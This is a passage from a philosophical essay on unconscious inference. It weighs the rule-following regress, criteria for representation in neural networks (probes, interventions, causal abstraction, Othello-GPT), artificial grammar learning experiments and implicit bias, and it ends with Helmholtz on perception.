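Some philosophers would deny that the first program infers anything. Paul Boghossian argued in 2014 that to infer, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, explain why this condition is attractive. Someone who believes *A and B* might come to believe *A* only because *B* reminds her of it. *A* does follow from what she believes, but she has only made an association, and the condition excludes it. The condition also allows for bad inferences, because people can take premises to support a conclusion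 that they don't support. And it makes inferring something a person does rather than something that merely happens in her.

But this condition threatens to restart the Tortoise's regress. If "taking" means believing that A and B support Z, the cyclist needs something very like C before she can reach Z. If C then serves as another premise, she needs D. Boghossian responds by treating the taking as part of following a rule rather than as a separate state. That stops the regress only if she can follow a rule without first inferring what it requires in the case at hand.

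*Literal Perceptual Inference* describes John Broome's alternative, that someone follows a rule if she is disposed to do a certain thing and to find it right by that rule. Her sense that the step is right isn't a premise, so no regress begins. But that sense may not contribute anything. If she would have reached the conclusion anyway, she doesn't meet Boghossian's condition, which requires her to draw it because the step seemed right. Crispin Wright drops this condition and holds that to infer is to accept a conclusion for the reason that one accepts the premises, though he doesn't analyse what acting for a reason involves.

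*Literal Perceptual Inference* defends a still more permissive account, on which a disposition to move from one thought to another is enough for reasoning, provided that moves of that kind tend to lead from truths to truths. An animal could then reason without any sense that it was reasoning correctly. This seems to imply that people who commit fallacies aren't reasoning at all. The paper replies that they often reason well about a problem they have misrepresented. Someone who ignores how rare a disease is, for example, may reason correctly as if half of all people had it. But this reply could excuse almost any blunder, which would make it hard to say what irrational reasoning is.

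On the permissive account, or if taking is only a disposition, the cyclist could infer that the rails are slippery without being aware of it. If taking has to be a conscious judgment, unconscious inference is impossible by definition, much as unconscious ideas were for James. But Boghossian was writing about deliberate, conscious reasoning, so his condition may not apply to anything else. *Literal Perceptual Inference* gives the example of someone who wakes from a nap with the solution to a hard problem, and presents unconscious reasoning as the obvious explanation. The explanation is less obvious than that, since James attributed such cases to conscious thinking that the sleeper forgets.

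Ludwig and Munroe apply the condition to inferences that a part of the brain supposedly makes and that the person could never become conscious of, as in many theories of vision. That part would have to take its premises to support its conclusion, which would make it a little man with its own beliefs and goals. We could not explain his inferences by those of further little men, because the explanation would never end. Ludwig and Munroe argue that if we can instead explain them mechanically, we could have explained the person's achievement that way from the start, without the little man's inferences. They accept that describing a process as if it were reasoning can help researchers predict what it will do.

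Ludwig and Munroe's argument is strong against little men but weaker against stored premises. We can explain every step of both bicycle programs mechanically, but only the first explanation has to include anything like item 1. So a mechanical explanation doesn't make a stored item unnecessary. Ludwig and Munroe would also deny that item 1 is a genuine representation, since nobody uses it as one. They may be right, but the regress doesn't establish it.

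### What has to go unrepresented

The regress depends on three assumptions: every step from premises to a conclusion relies on a rule, the system must consult a representation of that rule, and applying the rule after consulting it is another step of the same kind. Together they imply that a system must complete infinitely many steps before it reaches any conclusion. People do reach conclusions, so at least one assumption is false. Whichever it is, the system takes some step without consulting a representation of what licenses it.

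Ryle and Fodor could both accept that much. In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) draws the similarly modest conclusion that "some skills, at least" don't need instructions to guide them.

A system could represent any one of its rules, but it can't depend on consulting a representation of every rule it uses. For example, a logic teacher can write the rule that Achilles needed on the board and consult it while she checks a student's proof, as long as she relies on something else to apply it.

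The regress is even less relevant to the premise about wet rails. Only the first bicycle program stores that premise, but neither program faces a regress, because both rely on something built into their machinery and finish after a few steps. Someone who believes that the cyclist has an unconscious idea of slippery rails can therefore concede that part of her reasoning depends on mechanism alone. And James can't use the regress to show that the step from rain to the detour is one of the brain's short-cuts.

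## What makes an internal state a representation

If the label on item 1 in the bicycle program doesn't make it a premise about rails, something else must. People who disagree about what makes something a premise will describe the same discovery differently. If a neuroscientist found cells in the cyclist's brain that became active on wet mornings just before she turned, one philosopher might call that activity the hidden premise, and another might call it part of the steering.

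Many philosophers of cognitive science accept some version of the view that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could in principle be wrong. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns these three conditions into tests for language models. Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition.

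Information is the easiest condition to meet. Even Johnson's rock meets it, because its shadow carries information about the time. But the rock doesn't use that information, and if someone misjudges the time from the shadow, the mistake is the person's, not the rock's.

Harding includes the possibility of error among the criteria for representation because we want to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in BERT stands for parts of speech and stood for the wrong one here.

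Others drop the condition that a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the condition is unnecessary because neither a representation nor a misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes. The condition is harder to drop for an unspoken premise. If the cyclist still avoids the rails after the company has coated them, she is relying on a false premise on one account and has an outdated habit on another, and we couldn't state that difference without the possibility of error.

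### Representation or relay

The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that researchers use the word "representation" far too freely. Pulling a gun's trigger reliably makes the firing pin strike the cartridge, and the gun depends on this to fire, but nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger, because it is only a relay that passes a cause along. Ramsey thought that many supposed representations in brains and neural networks were relays too. He asked anyone who uses the word to show that a state actually serves as a stand-in for something.

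The possibility of error doesn't obviously answer him. A worn pin might slip forward when nobody has touched the trigger, but we could call that a false report only if we already thought of the pin as reporting something. The cells in the cyclist's brain raise the same problem. They respond to rain, they help turn the handlebars, and water from a leaking gutter might set them off on a dry day. Even if they do represent something, the obvious candidate is rain, and we still haven't found the premise about rails.

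Chalmers, unlike Ramsey, thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. They could agree about every part of the thermostat and still disagree about this, so no further experiment on thermostats would settle it.

Ramsey did accept that maps and models can count as representations. A driver can plan a route on a map because the lines on it are arranged like the roads. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from philosophical theories, including this kind of shared structure. The others are that a state carries information, helps cause behaviour, takes part in recognisable reasoning, and got its information through a process of selection, such as training. They argue that language models meet all five. As evidence of shared structure, they cite studies of how models represent colours and directions.

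Whether content counts as explicit can also depend on how a system stores it. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, attributes to Fodor and Pylyshyn the view that explicit content needs a distinctive physical unit whose form encodes it. But a network can store many contents across the same connections. Steiner points out that these connections may still have the function of indicating facts about the world, so Dienes and Perner's looser definition might count them as explicit. A premise about rails stored this way might therefore be explicit by their definition but not by the one attributed to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

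### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually test for information with a probe. They run a network on many inputs, record its activations, and train a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. Then they test the classifier on new inputs.

Harding explains what a successful probe proves. Let *Z* be the property and *h* the activations, and let *H* measure uncertainty in bits. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is the uncertainty that knowing *h* removes:

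I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*).

A probe's expected loss *L*, which measures how badly it predicts *Z*, can't be lower than H(*Z* | *h*), so the activations carry at least H(*Z*) − *L* bits about *Z*. If half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the subject's number. A useless probe, with a loss of 1 bit, gives a lower bound of 0, which doesn't prove that the information is absent.

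This creates a difficulty for general premises. If wet rails are slippery in every situation the cyclist meets, the uncertainty H(*Z*) is 0 and a probe has nothing to predict. Researchers would have to vary what she takes to be true, for example by comparing her before and after she hears about the coating. Chalmers makes a related point about theories of content. Theories based on information seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use work better for those concepts, though they often don't determine a single content.

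A successful probe also doesn't prove that a model represents the property being probed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the activations of a model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A reader can work out a sentence's grammar from its letters, but that alone doesn't make the letters a representation of the grammar.

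To test for use, researchers intervene on the activations, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced "spider" with "ant". In Harding's version, they weaken the information about one property, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If weakening the information about number leads to an even split, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

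Interventions can also test whether a model has misrepresented something. A researcher who thinks BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb can change the relevant activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If her explanation is right, BERT should then be more likely to accept the sentence.

### A network with an idle unit

A hidden unit can carry information about a network's inputs that the network does not use to produce its output. This happens in a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, *x*1 and *x*2, that are each 0 or 1, and two hidden units, *h*1 = *x*1 + *x*2 and *h*2 = *x*1 − *x*2. The output is computed from *h*1 alone, and is 1 when *h*1 is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

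| *x*1 | *x*2 | *h*1 | *h*2 | Probe for *x*1: (*h*1 + *h*2)/2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe is right every time. But if *x*1 is 1 and *x*2 is 0, and we change *h*2 from 1 to −1 by hand, the probe gives *x*1 = 0, while the output is still 1 because it doesn't depend on *h*2.

Our change also affected *x*2. A probe for *x*2 would be (*h*1 − *h*2)/2, and its reading went from 0 to 1. We had exchanged the two inputs, and the output should be 1 for either arrangement, so the unchanged output doesn't show that the network ignores *x*1. To switch off *x*1 alone, we would have to set both hidden values to 0, and then the output would fall to 0. This is why Harding requires an intervention to leave the readings of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. She accepts that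 researchers can only approximate this, because the same activations carry information about many properties and nobody can check them all.

The network carries information about *which* input is on but doesn't use it. It uses *x*1 only as part of a total, much as James's imagined listener uses the overtone. If we take the unit *h*1 to represent how many inputs are on, it does better on all three conditions. It carries that information, and the output depends on it. If a fault set *h*1 to 1 when both inputs were off, the output would be wrong, and correcting *h*1 would fix it. Ramsey could still call *h*1 a step in a sum rather than a representation.

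### The Othello board

In the best-known case where the results of a probe and an intervention agreed, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network in 2022 on the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no picture of the board. It learned to continue the lists with moves that were nearly always legal, though there are far too many possible games to memorise. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could determine from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

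When the researchers then changed the activity that corresponded to a black piece on a square into the activity for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers thinks this is stronger evidence than the probe alone that the network represents the state of the board. The result also partly answers Ramsey, because the network's moves depended on something that stood in for a board it had never been given as input.

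The successful probes were non-linear, so they could combine activations in complicated ways. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, had done badly at telling black from white. But in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if they classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes had failed because they had been trained to detect the wrong property. Tracking the board relative to the player about to move is sensible because the network has to predict moves for both sides.

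A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reported that the network seems to compute the board state from many separate rules, each covering a small area. If so, it can represent the whole board without containing any general rule of Othello.

A linear probe can fail even when it tests for the right property. In the toy network, *h*2 is 0 when the two inputs are the same and 1 or −1 when they differ, so a reader can tell from the table whether the inputs differ. But if we plot the hidden values as points, the inputs differ at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and match at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both pairs of points have their midpoint at (1, 0), so no straight line can separate them, and every linear probe fails.

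### Matching any network to any algorithm

If probes and interventions can be of any complexity, a powerful enough method can find almost anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed this for causal abstraction, a demanding kind of test. A researcher writes down an algorithm with a middle step and looks for a way to translate the network's activations into the value of that step. She runs the network on two inputs, moves the translated value from one run into the other, and translates the result back into activations. If the network's output always changes as the algorithm's would under the same change, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

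They proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, then any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that suitable activations in each layer could produce any output. The translation can then work like a codebook that identifies both inputs from their activations, finds the algorithm's answer, and supplies activations that make the network give that answer. In that case, the codebook performs all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

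They also tried this on language models, with prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The algorithm's middle step recorded the order in which the names appeared. With complex translations, the match was perfect even for untrained models, whose weights were still random. Those models could hardly have relied on a hidden premise about names.

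One reply is that a real match should extend to new cases. Sutter and colleagues' translation failed when they tested it on names it hadn't been trained on. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the general approach on this basis. They accept that loose rules for translation would give us too many representations, and argue that we should use generalisation and prediction to decide which translations to allow.

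Another reply is to allow only linear translations. In the experiment with names, these came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and they improved roughly as the model did. But this restriction would rule out any representation that the network encodes non-linearly, and linear translations can also mislead.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a normal English language model with one extra unit that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Yet a linear intervention can make it look as if gender controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

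For example, suppose the idle unit, *g*, is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, while *n* controls the verb, giving "is" below 0 and "are" above it. In both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", *n* is −1, so the verb is "is". We can also describe the same activity by its sum, *g* + *n*, and its difference, *g* − *n*. The man's sentence has a sum of −4 and a difference of −2, and the woman's has a sum of 2. If we move her sum into his sentence and keep his difference, we get *g* = 0 and *n* = 2, and the verb becomes "are", even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb. The intervention created the connection by mixing a unit that carries information with one that affects the output.

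They also found false features of this kind in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. An intervention that changes behaviour as predicted is therefore good evidence for a hidden premise only if the link it relies on also operates without the intervention. In the example, deleting the gender unit would not change the model's behaviour, whereas deleting item 1 from the first bicycle program would stop the detour.

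*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all the corresponding interventions, this may not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers hopes researchers will learn to use a full description of an AI system's workings to produce a running log of its attitudes, which he calls "thought logging". In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. He would also like "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. For the cyclist, a reason log would show whether a judgment about slippery rails led to the detour, as well as that she made the judgment.

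Current methods are a long way from this. One of the most promising is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes activations using a few active units from a very large set. Chalmers discusses one that Anthropic applied to a Claude model in 2024. It had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time, and many of the 34 million seemed to correspond to recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could use it to keep a log of active concepts. But a log that listed *wet*, *rails* and *slippery* wouldn't contain a premise about rails.

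In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained probes to recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. One probe found names, another found countries, and a third found which name went with which country. The method works only for kinds of statement that the researchers choose in advance. It also doesn't show whether the model takes the proposition as true or, say, has it as a goal.

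A complete log may also be impossible. Anyone who believes that wet rails are slippery arguably also believes that "wet rails are slippery or the moon is made of cheese", along with endless other statements of that form. One of Chalmers's suggestions is to record only attitudes active at the time. Interpretivists would doubt that even this shorter log has a single correct version. If the cyclist's premise was in a standing state when she turned, the shorter log would contain nothing about rails, the same as if she had turned out of habit.

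## Learning and judgement without stated rules

Researchers can't read a person's brain as closely as a network's activations, so psychologists who study unspoken rules invent a rule, show people examples of it, and test what those people can then do. The experimenter knows the rule, just as Bernheim knew the order he had given under hypnosis. But she still has to find out what her participants learned from the examples, because they could behave as if they knew the rule without having learned it.

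### A grammar with five letters

An artificial grammar is a set of rules for stringing letters together. Many experiments have used one with the letters M, R, T, V and X. Every string begins with M or V. If it begins with M, the next letters are any number of Ts, or none, and then a V. The string can end there, end after one more T, or continue through R and X to further letters. So MTTV, MVT and MTTVRX are grammatical. If the string begins with V, the next letter is always X, as in VXV or VXRR.

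VMV is ungrammatical because M never follows V. MVX breaks the rules less obviously. The pairs MV and VX both occur in grammatical strings, but X can follow V only when V is the first letter.

The American psychologist Arthur Reber published the first experiment of this kind in 1967, using a similar grammar. He asked students to memorise strings and didn't mention any rules. Those given grammatical strings soon memorised new ones faster than those given random strings. In a second experiment, students memorised grammatical strings, and Reber then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They were right about 79 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, though they could say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar. The students resemble the child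 in James's seventh proof, who applies an axiom she has never heard.

Two other explanations soon competed with Reber's. The students might have remembered fragments, such as pairs of letters, or compared each new string with whole strings they remembered.

| What a student keeps | Her judgement of MVX | Her judgement of strings in new letters |
|---|---|---|
| An abstract rule | She rejects it, because the order is wrong | She can apply the rule once she has matched the letters to it |
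| Letter fragments | She accepts it, unless she also remembers where pairs occur | She has to translate the new letters into old ones first |
| Whole strings | It depends how closely it resembles one she remembers | She looks for a remembered string with the same pattern |

### Pairs of letters

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested the second explanation by removing the grammar from what some students studied. They gave 59 French psychology students grammatical strings to study. Another 30 students studied only pairs of letters from those strings, with each pair appearing about as often as it had in the strings. Their list contained 14 of the 25 possible pairs and didn't show which pair comes after which.

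Both groups then judged whole strings. Students who had studied strings did better overall, partly because some test strings began with a letter that never opens a grammatical string, which students who had studied pairs could not have known. When Perruchet and Pacteau left those strings out, the students who had studied strings were right 59.3 per cent of the time and those who had studied pairs 61.0 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance.

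In a second experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau compared how well students detected forbidden pairs, as in VMV, and permitted pairs in the wrong place, as in MVX. A student's score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings she rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings she wrongly rejected, so someone who guesses or rejects everything scores about 0. Students who had studied grammatical strings scored 19.6 on forbidden pairs but only 7.0 on misplaced ones. Control groups that had studied random strings scored about 0 on both.

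So the students had learned a little about position, mostly for the first pair in a string. This also limits what the first experiment shows. *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning* points out that pairs alone are enough only if the test strings make position irrelevant, and that other researchers have found that people are sensitive to where a fragment belongs. But a student can know that VX comes at the beginning without knowing the grammar. By Davies's common-cause condition, she might tacitly know many small rules about pairs and their positions, with no single state underlying them all.

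In 1977, Reber and Selma Lewis asked people who had studied some of the strings a grammar can produce to unscramble letters into new grammatical strings. The frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions hardly correlated with those in the strings they had studied (.04). The correlation with the full set of strings the grammar can produce was much higher (.72), as though people had learned the grammar itself and not just the sample.

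Perruchet and Pacteau found a more ordinary explanation. The scrambled letters came from strings that people had not studied, so letters that were rare in the study list were common in the puzzles, and the puzzles themselves biased solutions towards the full set. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* then reported a test of this explanation. One group received only a list of pairs, from which nobody could have worked out the higher-level rules, and the same pattern of correlations appeared.

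### Remembered strings and new letters

The Canadian psychologists Lee Brooks and John Vokey defended the third explanation. They varied whether a test string was grammatical and, separately, whether it differed by only one letter from a string people had studied. People accepted the similar strings more often, as expected if they were comparing whole strings. But they also accepted grammatical strings more often than ungrammatical ones, and similarity didn't account for this difference.

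A string that differs by one letter from a studied string usually shares most of its pairs and triplets of letters as well. *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Redington and Chater, 1996) reports that Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire repeated the comparison after making those fragments equally common in similar and dissimilar strings. Similarity to a whole string then no longer mattered. This result favours the explanation based on fragments, at least when the test uses the same letters as the studied strings.

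Changing the letters looked like the best way to show that people had learned something abstract. Someone who studies MTVVVM and then sees BDCCCB can't recognise any pair of letters, but the two strings have the same pattern. In such experiments, people typically classify 55 to 60 per cent of new strings correctly.

That is a small effect, and Redington and Chater show how easily it can arise without training. Most researchers had compared their participants' scores with guessing. A few had tested untrained people, who in some studies were right 56, 57 or 60 per cent of the time. These people may have learned during the test, since half of the strings they saw were grammatical. One researcher suspected that the grammatical string MTV looked right to people because they knew the music television channel.

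Noticing one pattern can also produce most of the effect. In the standard materials, grammatical strings never begin with a repeated letter. Anyone who rejects only the strings that do will score 58 per cent. In *The Transfer Effect in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Tunney and Altmann (1999) repeated an earlier demonstration of transfer and found that people were using one cue to reject some of the ungrammatical strings. When a second experiment removed the cue, the effect disappeared.

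Redington and Chater still think transfer is probably real, because it has turned up in some well-controlled studies, but they deny that it shows people learned an abstract rule. Suppose a student remembers only which pairs of letters occurred and which letters came first, and then meets the string BDDC. If she reads B as M, D as T and C as V, she gets MTTV, and all its pairs are familiar. She can't translate BBDC into familiar pairs, because the strings she studied all began with M or V, and neither MM nor VV occurred. She can therefore reject it, and she has done all her abstracting during the test. Redington and Chater's models stored only pairs and triplets of letters, and they transferred far better than people do.

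### Conscious pieces and simple association

Perruchet and Annie Vinter turned these results into a general theory in 2002. They proposed that all mental representations are conscious, and that the other processes involved are ordinary memory and association, which represent nothing. The theory resembles James's and Opie's, but adds an account of how conscious representations come to match the structure of the world.

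Their main example is a person who listens to an unbroken stream of made-up words such as *bupada*. She hears a few syllables at a time as a group, at first more or less at random. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each hearing adds 1 point to the group's trace in memory, and the trace loses 0.1 points a second. If two syllables belong to the same word, she may hear them together every 5 seconds, so their trace grows, gaining 1 point for every 0.5 it loses. If one syllable ends a word and the other begins the next, she may hear them together only every 15 seconds, and their trace disappears in between. After a while she hears the words as units, although nothing in her has calculated which syllables tend to follow which.

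This could explain the grammar experiments if people are conscious of the fragments they use. In Perruchet and Pacteau's third experiment, 58 students who had studied whole strings rated each of the 25 pairs from 1 (sure they hadn't seen it) to 6 (sure they had). Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then calculated that the students would score 18.9 if each rejected every string containing a pair they didn't recognise. Other students had scored 17.2 in the first experiment.

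The match is impressive, but it shows only that conscious knowledge of pairs could have produced the judgements. The ratings and the judgements came from different people. A student may also rate VX highly because something she isn't conscious of makes it feel familiar, in which case the rating and the judgement have a common source that can't be identified from either one.

A more direct challenge uses a rule that fragments can't capture. In 2005, Gustav Kuhn and Zoltan Dienes tried this with short tunes whose second half inverted the first, so that a step up became a step down. People who had listened to such tunes couldn't pick out new ones that followed the rule, but they liked them better than tunes that broke it. Since the new tunes shared no fragments with the old, this looked like unconscious knowledge of a rule that spans a whole tune. But in 2009, Perruchet and others found that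 tunes that followed the rule also differed from those that broke it in simpler features, such as how often a tune covered a full octave. When the researchers removed those differences, the preference disappeared.

Subliminal words are harder for Perruchet and Vinter to explain. If people don't notice a flash of the word "butter" but it still makes them think of butter, something they weren't conscious of carried at least part of the word's meaning. Perruchet and Vinter have to say either that people were briefly conscious of the word or that the effect involved no representation. The first answer has the same weakness as Opie's appeal to unreported experiences.

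### When knowledge counts as unconscious

Failing to state a rule is poor evidence that someone knows it unconsciously. In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St John set out two requirements for tests of awareness. A test must ask about the information that people actually used (the information criterion), and it must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge (the sensitivity criterion).

Reber's question about rules fails the first requirement if his students were using pairs. It probably fails the second too, because people leave a lot out when they describe something in their own words. In 1984, Donelson Dulany and his colleagues made the task easier by asking people to underline the part of each string that made it grammatical or cross out the part that made it wrong. Those marks predicted their judgements almost completely. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry also found, in *Implicit and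 Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (1991), that people's assessments of isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings.

More recent criticism concerns the statistics. Researchers who want to show that learning was unconscious usually report that people did no better than chance on a test of awareness. A short test with few participants will often give that result even if the participants know something. In 2016, Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks reviewed 73 studies, with 181 analyses of awareness, of a task in which people find a target faster when its surroundings repeat. Many of the individual tests had not detected awareness, but in the combined results people recognised the repeated surroundings somewhat better than chance.

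Some researchers avoid this by testing everyone and then analysing only those who scored at chance. Shanks showed in 2017 that this can select people who do have conscious knowledge. Suppose everyone in a study has the same modest conscious knowledge, enough to average 60 per cent on a two-choice test. With 20 questions, about 24 people in a hundred will score 10 or less through bad luck. They will look unaware but show normal learning on the main task, because they know as much as everyone else.

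These criticisms make unconscious learning harder to demonstrate, but don't show that it never happens. Amnesic patients, for instance, classify new strings about as well as other people, although they are much worse at recognising the strings they studied. Defenders of a single memory system reply that the recognition test may require better memory than classification does.

Dienes and Berry, in *Implicit learning*, distinguish three possible meanings of "implicit". People may find the knowledge hard to put into words, they may perform at chance when a direct test requires it, or they may use it successfully without knowing that they have it. In the third case, for example, a student might say she is guessing on a set of strings but get 65 per cent of them right. Dienes and Berry call this knowledge below the subjective threshold. They considered this definition the most promising, but admitted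 that convincing evidence wasn't yet available.

### The parts of a known fact

On Dienes and Perner's account, someone can know something without knowing that she knows it because her mind may represent only some parts of the known fact. The other parts remain implicit in how it uses the parts it represents.

Knowledge involves a content, the attitude of knowing, and someone who has that attitude. Suppose a student has a state whose function is to indicate that the string MTTV is grammatical. This state is knowledge because it guides her answers as a description of the world rather than as a goal. She doesn't need a second state to indicate that it is knowledge, or that it is hers, though without one she will feel that she is guessing.

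The content also has parts, which Dienes and Perner illustrate with a game from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. A player calls out "cat" or "dog" as animals appear. Her word distinguishes cats from dogs but doesn't pick out the particular animal, because everyone can see which one she means. A mind could likewise represent a property without representing which thing has it, or that it is a fact that the thing has it. They argue that the parts become explicit in roughly that order, because a mind has to be able to represent being a cat to judge which of two animals is one.

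Representing something as a fact takes more than just representing it. In their example, a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. If everything she represented counted as true, she would confuse bananas with telephones. Keeping the pretence separate from her other beliefs would let her play, but to *know* what she is pretending, she needs a way to mark the thought that it is a banana as true and the thought that it is a telephone as make-believe.

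If this is right, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the cyclist's premise was represented. On a wet morning she might have an active state that stands only for slipperiness. The rest of the premise, that the rails are what is slippery and that they really are slippery, would be implicit in the way the state turns her away from them. Defenders of unconscious ideas could cite the state, and defenders of contentless mechanisms could cite what is left implicit. The danger is that an onlooker will fill in the implicit parts to suit herself. The same state in the cyclist might be described as "these rails are slippery" or "this street is slippery", with the difference supplied by whoever describes her.

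### Bias as a link or as a premise

People who learn a grammar make judgements they can't fully justify, and people also make such judgements about each other. Implicit bias is a quick, unintended tendency to respond better or worse to members of some group, often in people who sincerely reject any such preference. In the best-known test, people use two keys to sort faces and words. Many are faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when black faces do.

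The associative view holds that people link the group to something bad because the two have been repeatedly paired. The propositional view, which the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends, holds that people have unstated beliefs about the group, and that these beliefs can serve as premises. Unlike an associative link, a belief specifies how two things are related, so reasons should be able to change it.

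The case of the man who broke in to rescue children comes from experiments that Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson published in 2015. Learning about the fire reversed people's responses to him, even on indirect measures. Good news about him that didn't change how people interpreted the break-ins did not have this effect, which is hard to explain if people only add up pleasant and unpleasant pairings. The reversal also depended on people having enough attention to think the news over. Conscious reasoning therefore contributed to the reversal, and it may have created a new association.

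A 2013 experiment by Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan suggests the opposite. People learned about some creatures that ended an unpleasant noise and others that ended pleasant music. When asked, they said they preferred the creatures that ended the noise. Indirect measures showed a preference for the ones that ended the music, which reflected the sound each creature had appeared with rather than its effect on that sound.

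Long-standing biases are also much harder to change than first impressions of a stranger. In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine brief exercises on more than 6,000 people. All nine reduced racial bias immediately, but none had a detectable effect after a few hours or days. This fits the associative view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people don't usually give up a belief they have held for thirty years in five minutes either. The important question is whether a response changes *because of* a reason, and the results with the creatures are better evidence on that than the speed of change.

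Johnson compares this dispute with the one over unconscious perception, where sceptics ask first whether the state is unconscious and then whether it has content. The first doubt is serious for bias, because Adam Hahn and colleagues found in 2014 that people could predict fairly well how they would score on tests of bias towards five social groups. Many of them may therefore have been aware of the feelings that the tests detect without endorsing them.

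For the second doubt, Johnson draws on the philosopher Tyler Burge, who thinks that vision begins to represent things when it tracks an object through changing signals. A white berry still looks white when it is moved from blue light into yellow, although the light reaching the eye has changed completely. Applied to bias, Burge's idea suggests looking for a response that stays the same whether people learn of someone's group from a face, a name or an accent, and that disappears when they learn they were wrong about the group. A response tied to one accent would look more like a reflex. Some philosophers also ask whether a state belongs to the whole person or only to a part of her, but Johnson thinks this question has received too much emphasis.

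A variation on the creature experiment could separate the two views of bias more clearly. After people learn that a creature ended the noise, the experimenter tells them that the recording ran backwards and the creature actually started it. The creature and the noise occurred together either way, so a bare association between them should not change. If people relied on a premise about what the creature does, they should now respond to it more negatively than before, and the change should appear on measures that weren't used in training.

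To show that people learn the rules of an artificial grammar unconsciously, an experimenter would have to balance fragments, positions and repeated letters, and still find that people who studied grammatical strings judge strings in new letters better than a control group that studied random ones. The first group would also have to score at chance on a sensitive test of whether they consciously know the same information. If their advantage shrinks each time an experimenter removes another simple cue, as it did for Tunney and Altmann and for the upside-down tunes, knowledge of fragments is enough to explain their judgements.

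## Assumptions in visual perception

Vision scientists have to work out the rules of seeing from what people see, and especially from what they get wrong, because nobody invented these rules the way an experimenter invents a grammar. Some of these apparent rules look very much like unspoken premises.

### A distant man and a nearby doll

A man 1.8 metres tall standing 20 metres away and an 18-centimetre doll 2 metres away each fill about 5 degrees of your view, so their images on your retina are the same size. You still see a man of ordinary height in one place and a doll in the other. In the 1860s, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz explained this kind of perception by unconscious conclusions. He thought we work back from an effect on our senses to an idea of its cause, without being aware of it. Cavanagh (2025) notes in *Unconscious Inference* that the scholar Ibn al-Haytham had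 the idea more than 800 years before Helmholtz.

For the man and the doll, the missing premise is a piece of geometry. For small angles, measured in radians,

size ≈ distance × angle.

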